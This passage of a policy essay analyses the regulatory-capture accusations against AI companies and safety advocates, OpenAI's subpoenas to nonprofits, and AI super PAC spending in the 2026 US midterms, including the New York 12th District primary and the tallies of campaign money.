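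Ng and LeCun then signed a letter that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published on October 31. It was milder than their own remarks. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was the only protection, and warned that rushing into the wrong rules could concentrate power. They had some reason to act quickly, because President Biden had signed his executive order the day before. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reports that 28 countries signed a paper at that week's AI Safety Summit in Britain calling for closer scrutiny of the next generation of language models.

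The timing and content of these complaints suggest that policy proposals prompted them. The extinction statement was five months old by then, and the critics were objecting to licenses and possible limits on open models.

The accusers had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models, Ng invested in AI startups, and Gurley had made his career in venture capital. A LessWrong page describes an "advanced move" called *reverse regulatory capture*, in which an industry complains of capture to defeat regulation. The warning is useful, but a motive for making a particular accusation doesn't prove it false, just as Altman's interest in licenses doesn't prove that AI is safe.

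### What the large companies did

Most large companies opposed binding rules when legislators proposed them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Microsoft and Meta lobbied for the moratorium on state laws. This is evidence against the charge that large companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors.

The large companies' opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with the capture charge, because the bill exempted startups and so would have given them all of the costs and no protection. But if the large companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, they should have campaigned for a bill with a lower threshold, and there is little sign that they did. OpenAI also moved further from licensing as it grew. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By then OpenAI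 had far more customers to lose to competitors than it had in 2023, so a license would have been worth more to it.

OpenAI had not been consistent in 2023 either. Time magazine reported that June that the company had lobbied the European Union for lighter treatment of general-purpose models under the AI Act while Altman was touring the world asking for regulation. Altman risked little by asking the Senate for a licensing law, because Congress was not close to passing one, and the request made him look responsible. Seth Baum had predicted in 2018 that companies might express concern for this reason.

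Some people at these companies probably meant what they wrote. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write, concluded that self-regulation alone would "likely be insufficient" for frontier models. It presented voluntary standards as a foundation for stricter rules, but the three companies later treated them as a substitute, at least when a bill was pending.

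*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against giving a government agency control of AI, yet it describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for regulatory barriers to competition in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens would pressure a central regulator.

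### What studies of capture found

The most direct evidence comes from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers separately classified the answers.

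Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The definition covers weak or missing rules as well as rules that are too strict for small companies. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to bother. The other said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars, since the price already keeps small companies out.

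The experts named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for law | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or collaborating with academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
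| Shaping media coverage | 7 |

These numbers measure what worried the experts, and the table they saw may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and included nobody with inside knowledge of a company's plans. Most of the experts thought companies had not yet captured American AI policy. Still, people who study the industry and mostly distrust it were well placed to notice a campaign for exclusionary rules, and few of them did.

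One former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing new while its competitors have to catch up. This subtler motive doesn't depend on startups failing, and it fits later events better than the theory that large companies want barriers to entry.

Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, all held by the same Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. More of the witnesses came from the technology industry than from any other group. She sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer,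 but the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

All three ideas are arguments for light regulation. Blumenthal dismissed a pause because companies were in a "gold rush". But Leach goes too far when she writes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation that limits the companies' power. Altman asked for a licensing agency at the first hearing, and Blumenthal proposed one with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that September. Her study is good evidence about how witnesses described AI, but it can't show that their descriptions caused Congress to do nothing. She also classes Bengio as partly a representative of industry, though he used his testimony to warn about the technology.

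Yew and Judge (2025) reverse the usual accusation in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that companies use safety work to keep regulation away. In their account, companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too new to support a law. Further research then makes the promises look more credible without making them binding. One of their examples is Amodei's letter on SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

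This describes a real temptation, and OpenAI's record fits it. Amodei's letter is a weaker example, because he also wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The tests were immature, as Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo also argued. Yew and Judge add that the techniques may work even when companies use them this way. Their evidence is documents and public statements, which can show what an argument is useful for but rarely why somebody made it.

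In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles by hand, 75 of them from Reuters, for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. If companies had been winning favorable rules by frightening people, one would expect danger to be a leading justification. But Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news articles report public arguments far better than private ones. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* also describes AI regulation being attacked as "anti-innovation". Both groups are hostile to the large AI companies and would have little reason to overlook a campaign for strict rules.

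Companies also made less use of public comments than a theory of capture might suggest. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals to see whether businesses overwhelmed regulators with technical information. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. But companies that can get a private meeting may not need public comments.

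The best case for expecting capture remains theoretical. In a 2025 paper on AI safety and regulatory capture, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that companies could easily turn safety rules to their own advantage. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a risk of capture because officials depend on companies for technical knowledge and public fear makes strict laws popular. It adds that large developers have a motive, because quality-adjusted prices for AI models have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023 and newcomers keep catching up. R Street grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" but thinks companies could exploit them anyway.

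That is a sensible warning about future laws, but it gives no example of a leading developer lobbying for a rule that startups would have to follow and could not afford. R Street proposes letting private bodies and insurers set standards instead of governments, which several of Wei and colleagues' experts would have called capture.

### Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest case, because it did support binding rules. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why he found AI frightening. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

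The claim about the frenzy is easy to reject. Most of that year's state AI bills concerned subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination. Groups other than Anthropic sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in the month it passed.

The claim about startups is also weak. Amodei answered that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so Anthropic would gain nothing by hurting them. The main changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 would have made the bill less burdensome, and none would have extended it to smaller developers.

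Anthropic may still have gained an advantage over its larger competitors, in the way the congressional staffer described. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan. Anthropic had published one in 2023, so the law required little new from it, while Musk's xAI had to produce a plan. The gain was probably small, since xAI complied with a short and very general document. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would have asked for a requirement that was harder to meet.

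Sacks could have made a better case by citing Anthropic's position on chip exports. Anthropic has repeatedly urged the government to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese developers, including those that give away their models. Its stated reason is national security, and many people with no stake in the company agree. Both the company's interest and its stated beliefs favor the restrictions, so its support for them can't show which one it is acting on.

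The federal bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Across these episodes, Anthropic has asked for more regulation than its competitors wanted and less than most safety advocates wanted. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that believes in the danger and also has investors, but not from one trying to use regulation to destroy its rivals. Sacks himself had softened by September 2026, when he praised Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House accord.

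### The donors

In October 2023, Politico reported that a network funded by a few billionaires had placed AI advisers throughout Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Politico reported in December that Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organization that helped with Biden's executive order.

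This complaint is serious because congressional offices have little money for technical staff, so a free expert is hard to refuse. A funder that worries about extinction can choose fellows who take the subject seriously, and they will raise it without being told to, in meetings where nobody else would. Voters are unlikely to know who pays the fellows. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the funder had ties to companies that the fellows' host offices might regulate.

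But outside money of this kind is common in Washington, and most of it comes from industry. That December, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Some companies fund technical staff because they expect more moderate regulation in return. The former congressional staffer told them that more expertise in an office sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. A rule requiring every office to disclose who pays its fellows would cover both kinds of funding.

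To show that donors manufactured the concern about AI, critics would need to show that it depends on the donors' money. Open Philanthropy's history suggests that people who were already worried first persuaded the funder. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long critique in 2012 of the organization now called MIRI and advised against giving it money. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger and was publicly explaining why. Open Philanthropy's money then let many more people work on the problem.

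People who don't depend on donors are also concerned about AI. Hinton and Bengio had secure reputations and did not need grants. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. Safety advocates may have influenced those answers, but so did job losses, deepfakes and the products themselves. It is more accurate to say that donors enlarged the movement than that they manufactured it. Relying on donors is normal for advocacy groups. Jack Walker's survey found that most American interest groups of the early 1980s relied heavily on patrons. The largest campaign against AI safety rules is also funded by a handful of investors and executives.

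The donors' interests also vary too much for them all to be part of a single plot. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, who has no AI company to protect, had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, far more than Musk had given.

Critics moved on from the donors to the groups they fund. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether a British center for AI governance should have registered as a foreign agent.

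Horizon's fellowship program fits the provocation account poorly because it took the quiet approach, relying on private expertise rather than publicity. It began in 2022, and its low profile made the revelation sound sinister. Richard Ngo had this kind of influence in mind when he warned that safety advocates appear to seek power. Critics would have found it much harder to describe the movement as a hidden network if it had worked only through petitions and rallies.

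### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from converting into a more ordinary business, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its other critics. In 2025 it used the court case to look into hidden funding, sending subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, the youth group Encode, and the Midas Project, a small organization that monitors AI companies.

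Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena. The subpoena demanded his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was sponsoring that was then before the legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked him to identify every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Both denied that Musk funded them.

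Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief that supported Musk's side, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. Encode had filed such a brief, and a lawyer would normally want to know whether an outside group was coordinating with the other party. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a California safety bill, since Musk's lawsuit did not depend on the bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the situation did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

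OpenAI offered no public evidence at the time that Musk had directed either group. The demands were still a burden, since a nonprofit with a few employees has to find a lawyer and search its records even if it has nothing to hide. Critics will also be less willing to talk to a group if they expect OpenAI to read the messages.

If OpenAI wanted only to defend itself against Musk, this was ordinary litigation with some careless drafting. It was counter-mobilization if OpenAI meant to weaken the sponsor of a pending bill, and would then be one of the clearest cases of a company organizing against safety advocates. In either case, warnings about extinction had little to do with it. Most of the targets had objected to OpenAI's restructuring, on which billions of dollars of investment depended. The postponement account explains that choice of targets better than a reaction to publicity does.

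### The attacks on Altman's home

After the firebombing of Altman's house in April 2026 and a second attack there within days, opponents made the more serious accusation that warnings about extinction incite violence. Some accelerationists blamed the movement's rhetoric because the suspect in the firebombing had reportedly posted on PauseAI's chat server. Altman wrote that people had good reason to be anxious about AI, but asked everyone in the debate to tone down their language.

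The accusation is partly fair. Somebody who believes a warning that a company is likely to kill everyone on Earth may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. The warning can still be accurate, even if it inspires a crime or makes somebody money. Advocates who think the danger is real can't entirely avoid the risk of inspiring attacks. They can reduce it by condemning violence before it happens and by explaining why it would fail, since one firebomb does not stop a company with thousands of employees, let alone its competitors.

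Any attempt by opponents to use the attacks to discredit safety rules had little success in Washington. Two months after the attacks, President Trump ordered voluntary tests of hacking abilities, and members of both parties released a draft bill with mandatory audits. The movement may have lost donors or volunteers because of the attacks, though that is harder to see. The attacks cannot have caused the organized opposition, because Leading the Future had launched eight months before them.

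## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Campaign spending leaves a better public record than lobbying does. A super PAC that pays for advertisements about a candidate without coordinating with any campaign must report the amount and the candidate to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) as an independent expenditure. In 2026 these reports showed whom the opponents of AI safety rules attacked and roughly how much they spent, though not always where the money came from.

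### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, spends on Democratic races through Think Big and on Republican ones through American Mission. Its backers want light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of Molly White's Tech Influence Watch tracker, the network's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million by July, so these four people supplied most of the money on record.

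In April the network itself announced a much larger figure of more than $140 million raised by it and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may come from pledges and from money held by an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies fund, and the two share a strategist. The method works like this:

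1. A few donors build a fund so large that every candidate has heard of it.
2. The committee spends heavily against one or two candidates who favor strict rules for the industry.
3. It supports friendly candidates in both parties, so that it has allies whoever wins.
4. Its ads cover whatever moves voters in that district and seldom mention the industry.
5. Other politicians see what happened to the targets and leave the industry alone.

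Spending $8 million against each of the 535 members of Congress would cost about $4.3 billion. Spending $8 million against one member is nearly as effective if the other 534 draw the intended lesson.

Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Its best-known target, Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, says Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, which backs Fairshake, boasted that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career".

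AI committees followed the fourth step closely. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad did not mention AI, and that its closest reference was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois Democratic primaries, AI and crypto committees promised voters that their candidates would fight Trump. Such ads keep public attention on other subjects, which helps the industry because, as Pepper Culpepper found, it does best when voters are not paying attention.

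But this works only if voters don't care who paid. In Illinois they did care, or at least the other candidates thought they did, and the two industries' spending became a campaign issue. Fairshake spent $10.3 million there against Juliana Stratton's Senate campaign, but she won.

Companies in other industries use the same method. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts corporate gifts of $82 million to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, $50 million to Leading the Future, and $43 million to Win for America, a super PAC for online betting, through the first quarter of 2026. No movement was warning that cryptocurrency or sports betting might cause human extinction, so wealthy industries that fear regulation evidently spend this way without that provocation. This favors the postponement account.

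### Public First and Meta

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, and supports stronger rules for AI companies. It too has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, runs the Republican arm, Defending Our Values.

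Much of the money comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others set AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections.

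That restriction limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's research and lobbying, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to the super PAC backing Public First's most important candidate, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

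Funding through a nonprofit also makes the donors hard to identify. By July, Public First's three super PACs had raised $9.2 million but spent $20.8 million, according to Citation Needed, and the nonprofit presumably supplied most of the difference. The public could therefore trace a larger share of the industry network's money than of the safety network's. Critics who accuse safety advocates of hidden funding have a fair point here, especially since Public First campaigns for transparency.

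By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million. Its organizers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers often make such claims, but David Truman's theory also predicts this response, since each new association disturbs other groups and prompts them to organize.

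Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress opposed California's safety bills, gives the opposite order of events. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes him as doubting that any of this would have happened "absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws". He did not blame warnings about extinction. His account does not fit the dates very well, because Anthropic gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support in 2024 and did not endorse SB 53 until September 2025, a month after Leading the Future launched. His explanation is more plausible with the laws alone as the cause, and that version agrees with both the proposal and the postponement accounts.

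Smaller committees include the Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded and tech workers back. It seeks workers' rights as well as safety rules. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds another, You Can Push Back, which spends mainly to support AI regulation.

Meta stayed out of both networks and set up its own committees, which work on state races in Texas and California. The Texas Tribune found that one of them had spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices in Texas. This may be money well spent, because state legislatures passed every frontier safety law now in force in the United States, and their seats cost far less to contest than seats in Congress. Most trackers miss much of this spending because they follow FEC filings, which do not cover state races. Leading the Future is also active in the states and funded a committee for Byron Donalds, a Republican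 candidate for governor of Florida.

### New York's 12th District

The largest fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him.

Safety groups spent much more to support Bores, though estimates vary. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Sataua puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, and Rogelberg counts $19 million from all "pro-safety" committees. By any of these figures, at least $1.60 of AI money went to supporting Bores for every dollar spent opposing him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

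On June 23 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat in the state assembly, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

Leading the Future had beaten Bores, the author of a safety law, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores, and told both AI companies in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". If the donors wanted one fewer vote for AI regulation in Congress, their $8 million did not achieve that.

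The attacks on Bores may not have caused his loss. Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. They may have helped, but candidates often rise from single digits once voters learn who they are, and Bores also had at least $13 million in friendly advertising. Calvin's group supported Bores, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation.

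The result was no better for Public First, which had the larger budget but failed to show politicians that it could protect someone who wrote a safety law, as it had wanted to do. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the group had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

For both networks, the effect on other politicians mattered more than the seat. In the Fairshake model, legislators considering an AI bill are supposed to look at Bores and decide against it. But Bores was a little-known assemblyman who wrote a bill, became nationally famous, received far more money than the industry spent against him, and nearly went to Congress. Many ambitious politicians would accept the same outcome. The threat works much better when nobody is willing to fund the other side, as was mostly the case with crypto in 2024.

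Some evidence suggests that the spending did not scare legislators away from regulating AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won a primary for the state senate on the same day as the New York primary. He had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and had attacked AI super PACs in his campaign. Over the following months, members of Congress proposed stricter federal bills. This evidence is not conclusive, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record.

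The choice of target also offers some evidence about what provoked the opposition. By July, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, and Bores was almost the only candidate it had attacked. The network chose a legislator who had sponsored a law over a candidate who only talked about extinction, which suggests that it objected to binding rules. Yet Lasher had sponsored the same rules, and nobody in the AI industry spent heavily against him. Bores was more closely identified with the law and more vocal about it, and a committee that wants to make an example of someone needs a recognizable target. Visibility may therefore affect whom the opponents attack, even if it does not explain why they organized.

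### The general election

After June, the committees became much more cautious. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly in competitive races. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that just 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

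The network eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped fund the network, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The campaign finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers. This is probably right, but the committees also have a reason to support candidates in safe seats, who are certain to be in Congress next year and may remember the help.

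Some of the money is also hard to trace. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of his analysis. When a committee's payment passes through a new company, public filings may name only that company and not the other party. A watchdog group alleges that the arrangement breaks FEC disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

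The industry side's largest spending in a competitive race went to support Darline Graham, a Republican who had been filling her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in South Carolina since July. American Mission and a committee that supports data centers spent $4.8 million on her, according to Sataua. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the phrase. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, describes an ad from a group supporting Democrats that accused data centers of "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews won by more than four points in a very Republican state.

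The super PAC money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews proof of the charge. The effect is uncertain because Graham had also said in a debate that "we need to build data centers", which Andrews could have used even if the super PACs had spent nothing.

The table lists other competitive races alongside South Carolina's, with figures from Sataua and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money went into the primary for the same seat.

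| Race | Industry side | Safety side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
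| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |

Democrats won all of these races except Nebraska's, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. In Florida, the industry side backed the winner and Public First backed the loser. In Colorado, the safety side got the result it wanted. One could predict the results from the candidates' parties alone.

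### Counting the money

Published totals for AI campaign money range from about $50 million to $250 million. Most of them are correct, but they measure different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Primaries | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First only |
| $55.5 million | Mid-August | Spending by AI committees in federal races |
| $79 million | Early November | Spending by AI super PACs over the whole cycle, in 68 House and Senate races |
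| $107 million | Mid-August | Money AI committees had raised, including money not yet spent |
| $112 million | Election night | General-election spending by crypto and AI committees together |
| More than $180 million | Late September | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and to nonprofits that hide their donors |
| $250 million | Early November | Crypto and AI spending together, over the whole cycle |

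The August figures come from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), and the September figure comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). The election-night figure comes from *Election results*, another page of White's tracker.

The best estimate of what AI committees spent on candidates for Congress is $79 million. This is consistent with the larger total of $250 million, since White attributes $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves $80 million for AI. The two figures near $110 million are easy to misuse because one counts money that committees had raised, nearly half of it unspent, and the other is mostly crypto money. All of these totals leave out state races and much of what nonprofits spend. They also leave out pledges, which are not FEC reports. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with the White House's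 AI policy, pledged $100 million for the midterms, according to The Nation (2026).

Safety-side committees narrowly outspent industry-side ones in reported independent expenditures, but only when committees outside the two main networks are counted. The clearest evidence is the Transformer tracker cited by Rogelberg, which in late June listed nearly $28 million for "pro-safety" committees and $22 million for "pro-innovation" ones. Of the two main networks, the industry side's spent more. In July, Citation Needed reported $24.7 million for the industry side's Leading the Future and $20.8 million for the safety side's Public First.

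Rouhandeh's count from late October, which also seems to contradict the claim, evidently leaves out the Bores race. It includes more than $29 million from "AI booster" groups and $21 million from "AI-skeptic" ones. Rouhandeh names only two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from the skeptics, and Bores, who received at least $13 million, is not one of them. Adding Rogelberg's figures for that race, $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, brings the industry side to about $37 million and the other side to about $40 million. The total of $77 million is close to White's $79 million, which suggests the correction is about right.

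Counting other missing candidates could erase the $3 million lead. Some of the skeptical groups may also care more about data centers than about catastrophic risk. Still, the industry did not far outspend its critics in these elections, contrary to the usual picture. It raised more than they did and could have far outspent them, but it left over $20 million unspent. The safety side put nearly half of its money into one primary that it lost.

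### Why win rates mislead

By July both networks could point to high win rates. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Because the two networks were on opposite sides of the same argument, these win rates do not prove that either had influence.

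If a committee supports 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, it should expect 19 victories even if its ads do not change any votes. It can then truthfully tell the next candidate that 95 percent of the people it supports win, but that rate is not evidence that its ads work.

Candidates in the early Texas primaries had to win more than half the vote to avoid a runoff. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that Gober and Steinmann both did so, which means their races were never close. American Mission had spent $747,550 on one race and $511,025 on the other. Buckhout won her North Carolina primary by five points with the network's help, but lost in November.

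White did the same analysis for Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. Sherrod Brown, the senator it had boasted of removing in 2024, returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto money against him, so the industry lost its best example of what happens to politicians who oppose it.

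Low win rates can also mislead. Most of the Republicans that either AI network supported in the closest races lost, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in 2026, and a committee that gave money to Republicans in close races was going to lose most of them whatever its position on AI. Public First's defeats in Florida and Alabama and Leading the Future's defeat in Montana are therefore not evidence of how voters feel about safety rules.

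Anger over data centers makes the results even harder to interpret. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area, mostly because of the environment and their quality of life. These complaints are serious but have little to do with losing control of an AI system. Somebody who votes against a data center to protect the local water supply might accept one in another state, and may have no view on whether large developers should hire auditors.

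Safety advocates gained from this anger, though they had done little to cause it. In South Carolina it helped defeat the candidate on whom the industry had spent the most. But the anger could also shift their cause away from safety, as Anton Leicht feared a mass movement would, because a new member of Congress who won by attacking data centers will want to act on data centers first.

Nobody has a good estimate of the AI money's effect on votes, because there were fewer than 20 competitive races and two industries were spending in them. An estimate would require comparing many similar races with and without the money, to separate its effect from party, incumbency and other factors. Even that comparison would be difficult, because committees don't choose races at random.

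### How each side read the results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. The industry lost its most expensive race, and the new Congress does not look friendlier to preemption. But Public First left out of its statement the Republicans it backed who lost and its defeat in New York.

Leading the Future reacted more quietly to Bores's loss. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", which is mild language for a group founded to stop a wave of regulation. Calvin took the lack of celebration as an admission that the group had not caused the result. White writes that neither crypto nor AI companies admitted after November that they had lost.

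Kovacevich thinks another contest like the one in New York is unlikely. He correctly predicted that Democrats would take Congress, and he expected them to work on bipartisan AI legislation regardless of what the super PACs did. That would give the super PACs less reason to fight over elections and more reason to lobby sitting members of Congress.

Neither network's plans for 2028 are clear yet. Leading the Future can carry its remaining $20 million into the next campaign, and its main donors could fairly easily replace what it spent. Defeat might persuade them to stop, as Altman's remark suggests, or to spend earlier and on Democrats. In November, a Democratic group also began work on how to address voters' concerns about AI before the next presidential election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

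## Surveys and experiments on public opinion

Those who lobbied against safety bills and paid for campaign ads were mostly investors, companies and trade groups. If enough ordinary Americans also turned against safety advocates, surveys should show it.

In a mass backlash, ordinary people react to a movement's demands by supporting them less than before. In an elite-led backlash, people with money, office or a large following organize against the movement, while public opinion may hardly change. If the warnings of 2023 caused a mass backlash, support for AI safety rules should have fallen afterward, or one party's voters should have moved away from the other's.

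### Worry about AI since 2021

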